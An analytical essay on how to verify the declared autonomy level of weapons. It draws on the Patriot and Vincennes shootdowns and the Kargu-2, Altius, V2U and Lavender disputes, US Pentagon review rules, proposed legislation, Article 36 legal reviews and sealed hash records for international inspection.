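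When a turret goes missing, the army can no longer be sure who controls its key and should stop accepting reports signed with it. If every turret has a different key, the loss casts doubt on only one turret's reports. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns which devices run a weak version of the software can aim attacks better, so armies will want to keep reports secret even when they have nothing to hide about autonomy.

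The most serious limit of attestation is that the weapon's owner may be able to forge its reports. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the user or owner of a device must be unable to extract or modify its keys, to prevent such forgery. Phone makers can arrange this because they build the phone and someone else owns it. A state, however, may own the weapon, control the factory and hold all the keys, reference values and event records. Attestation then lets a defence ministry check its crews and depots, but it offers little to a foreign inspector or anyone else who doubts the ministry.

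Dividing these powers among separate offices helps within one government. The program office could sign the software, the test office could keep the reference values, and an inspectorate outside the chain of command could receive the hashes of the event records. If the program office installed an uncertified build, the resulting reports would not match the test office's reference values. If a unit edited its records, they would no longer match the inspectorate's hashes.

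## What accidents and disputed deployments show

Accident investigators can see records that no foreign inspector would. After a weapon kills the wrong people, they may read its logs, question its crew and find out which mode it was in. They usually publish only part of what they learn, but even a summary can help show which of the five claims behind a declared level (intention, capability, present settings, practice and permission) were true when the weapon fired.

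### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of how the Army had come to use Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led a study of its crews after the shootdowns. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear missile attack. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode. About seven years later, in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to direct each step, and the Army then came to rely on it.

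The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an automatic query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but got no reply. The crew fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

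Several things had gone wrong before the crew had to decide. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery could have queried the aircraft with simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

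The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. This means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and is not a finding about the weapon's mode. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 paper by Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, states that the Patriot was in a semi-autonomous mode and that an operator approved the shot. The paper misdates the shootdown by two days, but the British account also says the crew made the decision.

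If so, Patriot's settings matched the label "semi-autonomous", and only the claim about practice was in doubt. CNAS attributes the approval to automation bias. That may be too hard on the crew, because the British summary mentions nothing on their screen that contradicted the computer. Sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later moment. A timed recording of the screen and the approval would show what the crew saw and how long they had. A report of the battery's full configuration, unlike a reading of the mode switch, could have revealed the missing codes before anyone fired.

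### Two accounts of the second shootdown

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to "ready". On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the summary that US Central Command released 20 months later. That summary differs from Hawley's 2017 account.

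| | Central Command's summary | Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the radars detected | The F/A-18, which two batteries and a command centre took for a missile | A false missile track, caused by radar interference |
| What the command centre ordered | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to "ready", after which the first available one fired automatically |
| Why the aircraft was hit | The crews believed it was a missile | The interceptor looked for a missile that did not exist and found the aircraft |
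| Discipline | None warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order |

The autonomy level of that shot depends on which account is correct. According to Central Command, people chose the target but misidentified it. According to Hawley, nobody ordered a shot. The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode.

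Hawley's version explains more, and his team had read documents from the classified inquiries. But his 2007 report describes the F/A-18 as "misclassified", which is closer to Central Command's version. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, reports that Patriot radars could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The false track may therefore have come from the F/A-18 itself, which would partly reconcile the two versions.

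The disputed claim concerned the present settings, and a single log entry could have settled it. Central Command is right if the recorded cause of the launch was a command to fire, and Hawley is right if it was the change from standby to ready. Launcher status was in effect an autonomy setting, although nobody seems to have treated it as one. Standby did require a person to act before the computer could launch, but returning the launchers to "ready" released fire at every active target at once, so that action was not equivalent to selecting a target.

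### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005) published a short summary of a classified report on Patriot's performance. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. The board blamed the identification equipment, which had done badly in many training exercises, and poor links between air-defence systems. It also criticised Patriot's operating protocol, which it called "largely automatic". That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board wanted operators to have more control, and warned that there was often too little data to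 establish exactly what had failed.

The board's phrase "largely automatic" is hard to reconcile with the Patriot crew's approval of the shot that hit the Tornado, unless the board meant the whole routine, in which the computer classified the target and the crew had learned to agree. The Army's own findings point to that reading. Hawley quotes the classified inquiries as criticising "rote drills" and a culture of trusting the system without question. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports a July 2003 briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at tracking other aircraft had declined.

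Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. His conclusion is a persuasive warning to commanders, but it would be a poor basis for classifying weapons because the same Patriot would change level whenever a new crew came on shift. Crew performance is better recorded as separate evidence about practice.

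The Army changed its training and added oversight of firing decisions. But in an operational test of new Patriot software a few years later, Hawley's team still saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft that resembled the real ones of 2003. In 2017, Hawley wrote that such incidents continued in tests.

### What commentators in 2026 draw from Patriot

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, apparently because of friendly fire, and all six crew members survived. The same day, Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, compared the losses with the two Patriot shootdowns and concluded that such accidents remain a hazard regardless of technology and training. Nobody had yet published the cause, so the comparison rested mainly on the setting and the outcome.

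*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, lists Patriot among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. It argues that the main risks of such weapons come from their design, not their operators. It also argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so certification should come before the contract. Patriot partly supports this, since its all-or-nothing automatic mode gave crews few ways to intervene. But the combination of automatic mode and launchers on standby was improvised during a war, so a certificate issued before the contract would probably not have covered it.

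In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. The 41,000 coalition flights around the Patriot batteries suggest that the sky can be confusing too. Ramos defends human judgment even though his own once led him to give an order to fire that wounded two of his men. He was a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, and radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same place.

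### USS Vincennes

In the worst accident of this kind, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was chasing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes could automate everything from tracking to firing, but the crew made the decision to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655. *Machine Failing* recounts that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the official inquiry found that the airliner had been transmitting a civilian identification code, not a military one.

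It is still uncertain why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Official inquiries blamed stress and an expectation of attack. Others blame the display, which showed altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. One of the engineers who built Aegis had pushed for a rate indicator without success. A third explanation is that Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been given information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

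No claim about the ship's autonomy level was false in this case. The crew selected the target, and decided to fire about four minutes after it first appeared on radar. A perfect log of approvals would have confirmed that Aegis was semi-autonomous in that engagement, but it would not have prevented the passengers' deaths. The system's data did let investigators distinguish what Aegis had displayed from what the crew said.

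In a similar case in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes Navy investigators, who found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

These cases do not show that automatic fire would have done better. CNAS argues that the autonomy level matters even if people and software make mistakes equally often, because different people tend to make different mistakes, while identical software can repeat one mistake across a whole force. In 2003, people noticed that Patriot was failing and stopped it. If nobody had been able to stop it, it might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft.

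### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the Patriot and Vincennes cases, the weapons' owners at least investigated. Disputes about a weapon's autonomy level are harder to resolve when the only people with the records do not want to publish them.

The best-known dispute concerns the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a United Nations panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya reported that government forces had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts took this as the first known use of a fully autonomous weapon against people. STM disputed that description and, according to Just Security, states that the drone's precision strikes are meant to be carried out entirely by a human operator.

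The panel described what the drones' software could do and, less clearly, how Libyan forces had used it, while STM described what it intended. Both descriptions could be accurate because they were partly about different things.

The missing data link doesn't show whether the Kargu-2 chose its own targets either. That depends on whether an operator picked each target before the link was lost. Just Security notes that early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target after losing contact, but an operator had already selected it. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, the drones that struck Russian airfields could also adjust their course without a signal, but operators chose the final target groups on their screens.

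That fact would be in the control station's record, if there was one. The record would include the time of each selection, the time the link dropped, and the settings loaded before launch. The panel published no such record. No copy on board would have survived the strike, and the ground equipment belonged to one side in a civil war. Wreckage might have revealed a camera and a processor, which would support a claim about what the drone could do, but not about which mode it was in when it struck.

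### Anduril's Altius

Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", while its chief executive has said that an operator decides on every target. Just Security concludes that a drone that could be autonomous is reportedly operated semi-autonomously, "by system design and standard operating procedure".

The claim that the Altius needs consent to attack is about its present settings, or even its capability, if the design prevents it from attacking without consent, but about permission if only procedure does. No published source shows how much the restriction depends on design and how much on procedure. The answer would be in the list of settings, the names of the people who can change the consent rule, and a signed report of the values loaded in drones in the field.

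Establishing how the drones are used in practice would require separate evidence, especially since Anduril advertises teams of drones under one operator. The chief executive's interview dates from 2023, and a software update since then could have made the answer outdated.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security repeats reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has the drone's hardware. Its military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the drone carried a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor of a kind often used for image recognition, and that its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets by itself.

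The processor alone is weak evidence that the drone can choose its own targets. The same part could guide it to a target that an operator had picked, or help it navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The disputed capability depends on the installed software. If Ukrainian engineers recovered a readable copy, they could check whether it allows the drone to attack a target it has recognized without an operator's approval. Showing that Russian crews let the drone choose would also require mission files or flight records from drones that failed to explode.

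Ukraine could let independent engineers examine a copy of the V2U, but publishing the results would show Russia what Ukraine knows and might help Russia fix weaknesses. Until such results are published, any judgment of the V2U's autonomy level depends on Ukraine's word. Ukraine is well placed to know the level, but it is at war with Russia, which uses the weapon, and it benefits from making the weapon sound alarming.

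### Approvals that take seconds

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and handled dozens a day. According to the officers, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, someone who approved 50 names in a day would approve about five wrong ones, unless the 20-second check caught them.

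The army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Lavender only chooses targets and fires nothing, so whether it has an autonomy level depends on whether the definition covers such software. Even if it does, the army's reply doesn't address the officers' account of what happened in practice, because it describes only what was permitted. Analysts may have had orders to examine every target and still have spent 20 seconds on each.

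The software's access records could settle this better than more interviews. They would show when each analyst opened and approved a file, and which documents they looked at. The share of names that analysts rejected would also help, especially if someone later established which names were wrong. The army has not published such figures.

### What case reports leave out

Secrecy limits even the best of these sources. The Army's inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns and the full report of the Defense Science Board are classified, and Central Command's summary did not explain how trained crews mistook a jet for a missile. *Machine Failing* also points out that the military officers who run such inquiries tend to avoid examining the design process. The official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never names the company that developed Aegis.

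People also investigate mistakes far more than successes. The published inquiries do not establish whether a person or the software selected the target in Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi missiles, because the missiles were real and nobody complained. Knowing this would teach an inspector as much about Patriot's autonomy level as knowing the same about its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

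Without a count of uneventful uses, it is almost impossible to calculate a failure rate. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the rate of mistaken shots at no more than about one in a million per observation. Neither figure shows which mode was safer. If CNAS is right, one shootdown happened in each mode, but no public source gives the number of hours the batteries spent in either.

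## Official reviews, independent audits and international inspection

Accident investigators arrive after the damage. Other people ought to catch a false declaration earlier, and in the United States at least six groups have some part in this:

| Who | When | What they decide | What they mostly rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program office | Before formal development and before fielding | Whether the weapon is exempt from senior approval | Its own design records |
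| Senior Pentagon officials | At the same two points, unless the weapon is exempt | Whether the weapon allows enough human judgment | Documents and test results from the program |
| Military lawyers | Before development, fielding or modification | Whether forces can use the weapon lawfully | A description of the weapon and its planned use |
| The operational test office | Before fielding and after important changes | Whether the weapon works in realistic conditions | Trials |
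| Regional commanders | During operations | Whether units stay within the approved use | Reports from those units |
| Congress and its auditors | At any time | Whether the department follows the rules | Documents that the department provides |

The January 2023 directive does not give any of them the job of confirming the declared level from the weapon itself.

### Which weapons need senior approval

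The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and that someone will watch for changes in how people use it. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approvals.

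There are four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to be autonomous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and fire only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

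The second exemption could cover much of what the turret does. If each configuration were a separate weapon, the 288 would divide like this:

| What the configuration allows | Number | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires only at targets an operator selected | 80 | Exempt as semi-autonomous |
| The software can choose targets, but the operator can stop it | 64 | Probably exempt as supervised defence of a base |
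| The gun can end up in automatic mode, where the operator cannot stop a single engagement | 144 | Required |

Some of the 64 are doubtful. Half of them finish the current engagement after the link fails, when the operator can no longer stop it. Half have the target list "any small aircraft", which might include one with a pilot aboard, and it is unclear whether a piloted aircraft counts as equipment. These two groups overlap, and 16 of the 64 have neither problem.

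The maker of a base-defence gun may therefore lose nothing by admitting that it is "supervised". Makers of attack weapons such as the drone swarm have a stronger incentive to declare too low a level, because the defensive exemptions don't cover those weapons.

### Whether a rule about intention can catch an unused mode

The approval rule applies to a whole weapon, including any automatic mode, but its exemptions depend on intention, and the directive's wording allows two readings. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons refers to how a mode is intended to *function*. On that reading, a turret with an automatic mode cannot qualify, because engineers wrote that mode to fire without an operator. The sentence that introduces the exemptions refers instead to how a weapon is intended to be *used*, as does the accompanying flow chart, where the test is whether the weapon is "only intended to be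 used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". On that reading, a turret with a locked automatic mode may be exempt from review.

If the army plans to use automatic mode during mass attacks, both readings cover it. If the maker left the mode in for another customer and locked it, only the first reading covers it. If nobody noticed that a failed link can start automatic operation, neither reading clearly covers it, since nobody intended that combination.

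A rule about capability would cover all three. It might exempt a weapon only if no setting that can be loaded without installing new software lets it fire at a target that no operator selected. The department had a respectable reason not to write the rule this way, because missiles that lock on after launch would not qualify for the exemption, even when their crews use them with great care, and would need a separate rule. Programs would also have to produce technical evidence where a statement of purpose may now be enough.

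Programs must keep a record of each exemption decision, but the directive assigns nobody to check these records. A working group of officials, lawyers and testers can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only when a military service or agency asks. The records would be much more useful if they listed every installed mode and the settings assumed in each decision.

The ban on using a weapon outside its exemption closes part of the gap because it covers how units employ a weapon as well as how they modify it. A crew that unlocked automatic mode would therefore need the senior officials' approval even if nobody had altered the program. Regional commanders can enforce the ban only with signed reports or event records from the weapons.

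The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the waiver as a loophole. A waiver may be justified while a base is under nightly drone attack, but it should need a new justification when the attacks stop.

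It is hard to judge how well the Pentagon's senior review works because hardly anyone outside the department has seen it used. In 2019 the department said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had triggered the full process. Officials have since declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

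A decade without a review could mean that the department built no weapons that needed one, that the exemptions covered them all, or that programs chose descriptions of their weapons that avoided review. Misunderstanding may also have contributed, because an officer who believes that autonomous weapons are forbidden has little reason to ask for permission to build one. In 2021, a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that department policy required a human to authorise every engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong".

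### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

No updated directive has become public since the 3 September deadline in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, so the approval rules above are still the latest public ones. Some of the replacement rules may stay secret, because the White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues within the same 90 days. Standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI were due for internal review by 3 October, to be published only "where appropriate".

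The memorandum's main complaint is that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. The complaint is especially strong for weapons like the turret, because a base that waits a year for a better defence against drones is exposed for that year, and deaths in an attack matter as much as deaths caused by a faulty gun. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued guidance in autumn 2026 to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

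The argument for fast reviews is stronger for software. If a review took three months and the maker updated the turret's software monthly, the approved version would always be about three versions old, and a fix for a dangerous fault could wait in the same queue as every other update.

No weapon had gone through the senior review by 2022, so the review cannot have delayed many weapons directly. It may have discouraged programs from choosing designs that would have needed it, but that effect is harder to measure. Much of the delay that commanders complain about probably comes from buying and testing weapons in general.

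Officials could speed up reviews without giving up the check by approving the rules for acceptable settings once and letting crews and planners change anything within them. Software updates would need only automatic tests unless they changed the firing or approval code. Those updates, and any request to relax a rule, would go back to the officials. This takes more work before the first approval but much less afterwards.

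Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the deadline within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that a rapid update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in allied countries as a result, which gives adversaries a reason to cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. If a turret switches to automatic mode when its link fails, an enemy would only have to jam the link as a friendly aircraft came in to land. Gallego asked six questions about safeguards, intelligence assessments and briefings for allies, but did not ask how the department knows which mode its weapons are in.

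The organisation around the directive is also changing quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is meant to start operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners are to discuss special purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026. If the command both buys and uses weapons, it will be very important for someone outside it to read the exemption records.

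### What Congress has proposed

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed want to put the review into law, where a new directive could not remove it. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make approvals expire after three years, so old decisions would have to be re-examined, which the directive does not require. It would also require review of autonomous weapons that the directive exempts.

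In other respects the bill is looser. One under secretary would carry out the reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The exemption for supervised defence would no longer require people to be present at the place the weapon defends. The bill's testing rules would not apply to exempt weapons either, so a turret declared "supervised" might be neither reviewed nor tested. Another exception would cover weapons that no operator watches continuously, if the secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.

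The bill also introduces two "levels of human judgment", which are based on the risk to life if the weapon fails, not on what the operator does. Level 1 means little or no risk, and Level 2 means moderate or high risk. A turret firing bullets would be at Level 2 in all 288 configurations.

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of this in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft adds requirements for human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of target-selection data and logic (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

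The record-keeping rule is probably the most useful part for checking a declared level, if "logic" includes the settings in force and the reason for each permission to fire. The repository would help investigators spot a fault that several units had encountered separately. Each entry should give the full configuration, because firing without approval is normal in supervised mode but means the declaration was false if the declared mode was approve-each-target.

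It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. According to Liang, the version approved by the House committee would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more discretion. The Senate committee's bill failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote. In September, the watchdog group POGO expected negotiators to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. No agreed version had been found by early December.

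### Auditors with fewer staff

The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work as expected. Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size. Another Pentagon office has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

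Unlike that audit of an office, an audit of declared levels would examine weapons, and it need not be large. Auditors with security clearances could compare the exemption record for one type of turret with the list of settings in its software, and demand signed reports from turrets chosen at random. If 59 turrets from a large fleet all had a permitted configuration, the auditors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the fleet did not. They should choose the day as well as the turrets, since a unit that expects a check can change its settings beforehand.

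### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to conduct a legal review of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops or acquires. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires such reviews for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and for modifications, so declaring a lower level of autonomy does not avoid a review.

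In its 2006 guide to Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review among those that need review. Installing build 2 on the turret could count as a modification, but switching to a mode the turret already had is harder to describe as one. However, Article 36 also covers new *methods* of warfare, meaning ways of using weapons. If the lawyers considered only the "approve each target" mode, an army that starts using automatic mode arguably has a new method, even though the software is the same.

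An army can avoid arguments over whether a review covered a particular setting by having its lawyers list the settings they considered and treating all others as unreviewed. Without such a list, a dormant mode could easily go unexamined, because reviewers concentrate on a weapon's expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse.

A favourable legal review is weak evidence that a weapon is semi-autonomous, because the settings that matter most to a lawyer are not always those that change the autonomy level. Extending the target list from three drone models to any small aircraft could put a civilian pilot at risk. Distinguishing military from civilian targets is the central legal issue, but this change does not affect who selects the target. Changing the default after eight seconds from "drop the target" to "fire" moves the selection to the software, yet a lawyer might see little difference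 if the airspace contains only hostile drones.

Article 36 does bind Britain, where military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre review new weapons at several stages of procurement. Britain has no equivalent of the American list of exemptions, and its test of human control is broader. The ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that this involvement could consist of setting a system's operating limits in advance. Under that policy, the person who loads the turret's target list and zone may be exercising the required control. A British inspector would therefore need to know who chose those values, when, and for what situation. Knowing whether anybody pressed an approval button could be less useful to that inspector than to an American one.

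### What AI suppliers can see

OpenAI, which supplies AI models to the Pentagon, says it can check, within limits, how the department uses them. When it announced its agreement with the department in February 2026, it said the department would reach its models only through the cloud. This would let OpenAI verify independently, partly with automatic classifiers, that nobody used the models to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic, another supplier, told a federal court the following month that it could not see what military users entered into its models or alter models already running on military systems.

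Even a supplier that reads every request sees only part of the weapon. A request to rank ten objects in a picture by threat looks the same whether the answer goes to a person or straight to a gun. The supplier would also have trouble acting on what it found. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets NSPM-11 as preventing a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns.

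### Sealed records for foreign inspectors

Another government has far less access than any of these groups, and the weapon's owner can change the settings once its inspectors leave. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both physicists, proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted states to show, after the event, that people had controlled each attack, so that inspectors would not have to prove that a weapon was incapable of attacking by itself. In outline, the method works like this:

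1. During each attack, equipment records what the operator saw and did, and who was responsible.
2. The state keeps the record secret but computes its hash.
3. The state sends the hash to an international body, which stores it with the time of arrival.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the body asks for the record and checks that it still produces the same hash.

Nobody approved the turret's shot at track 18. If the body held the hash of that shot's record, it could detect any approval the state added later.

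Armed forces are most likely to object on grounds of secrecy. The hash addresses much of that concern because nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The state should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, in case the contents are predictable enough to guess. The number and timing of the hashes could still reveal how busy a unit was. To hide that, the state can combine a day's hashes in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs until one hash is left, and send only that one. If there were 1,024 records that day, the state can later prove that a particular record was among them by revealing that record and ten hashes.

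Opening a record might still expose a sensor's range or an operator's tactics. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention raise a similar problem, and the convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment while inspectors work. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of showing that data have some property without revealing the data, might go further. In principle, it could show that every permission to fire in a sealed record followed a valid approval, but not that the record itself was accurate.

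Misleading records are a more serious difficulty than secrecy. The state owns the recorder, so it could enter invented approvals or have a clerk press the button for every target. A short deadline for sending the hash leaves less time to invent a convincing record, but doesn't help if the software generates a false one as the gun fires. A state might also send no hash. Numbering the records consecutively would expose a missing one only if the recorder could be trusted. Outsiders have a better chance of detecting the omission when wreckage, satellite pictures or witnesses reveal an attack on a day for which no hash arrived.

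Rapid software changes defeat an ordinary inspection but do less damage to this scheme, because each record applies to the software running at the time. The scheme needs a recorder that stays the same while the weapon's software changes. A small sealed unit that inspectors have examined, connected to the approval button and the trigger circuit, would be easier to trust than a logging function inside the fire-control program. For a drone that explodes on its target, the ground station would have to keep the record.

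Sealed records provide evidence only of how weapons have been used in action. An army could build thousands of drones with a hidden autonomous mode, use them under human control for years, and keep perfect records until it switched the mode on. Altmann and Frank Sauer returned to such records in a 2017 article in the journal *Survival* because inspecting software beforehand offers little lasting assurance. In *AI Verification* (2021), Matthew Mittelsteadt of Georgetown University looked more broadly for ways to detect a forbidden use of AI in a weapon and found that few practical ones had been proposed. A treaty could add inspections of hardware, such as a physical interlock between the operator's switch and the trigger, but that would exclude many weapons that armies want to keep.

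### The decision in Geneva

Governments may soon have to decide how much review, auditing and inspection they want. They agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The conference left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

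Both countries would probably resist foreign inspectors too, and the convention under which the talks take place has none. The negotiators could more easily agree that each state must keep engagement records, including the settings in force, and leave open who may read them. The US Senate committee's draft already includes part of this requirement. States could later send hashes abroad, but only for attacks they had recorded properly.
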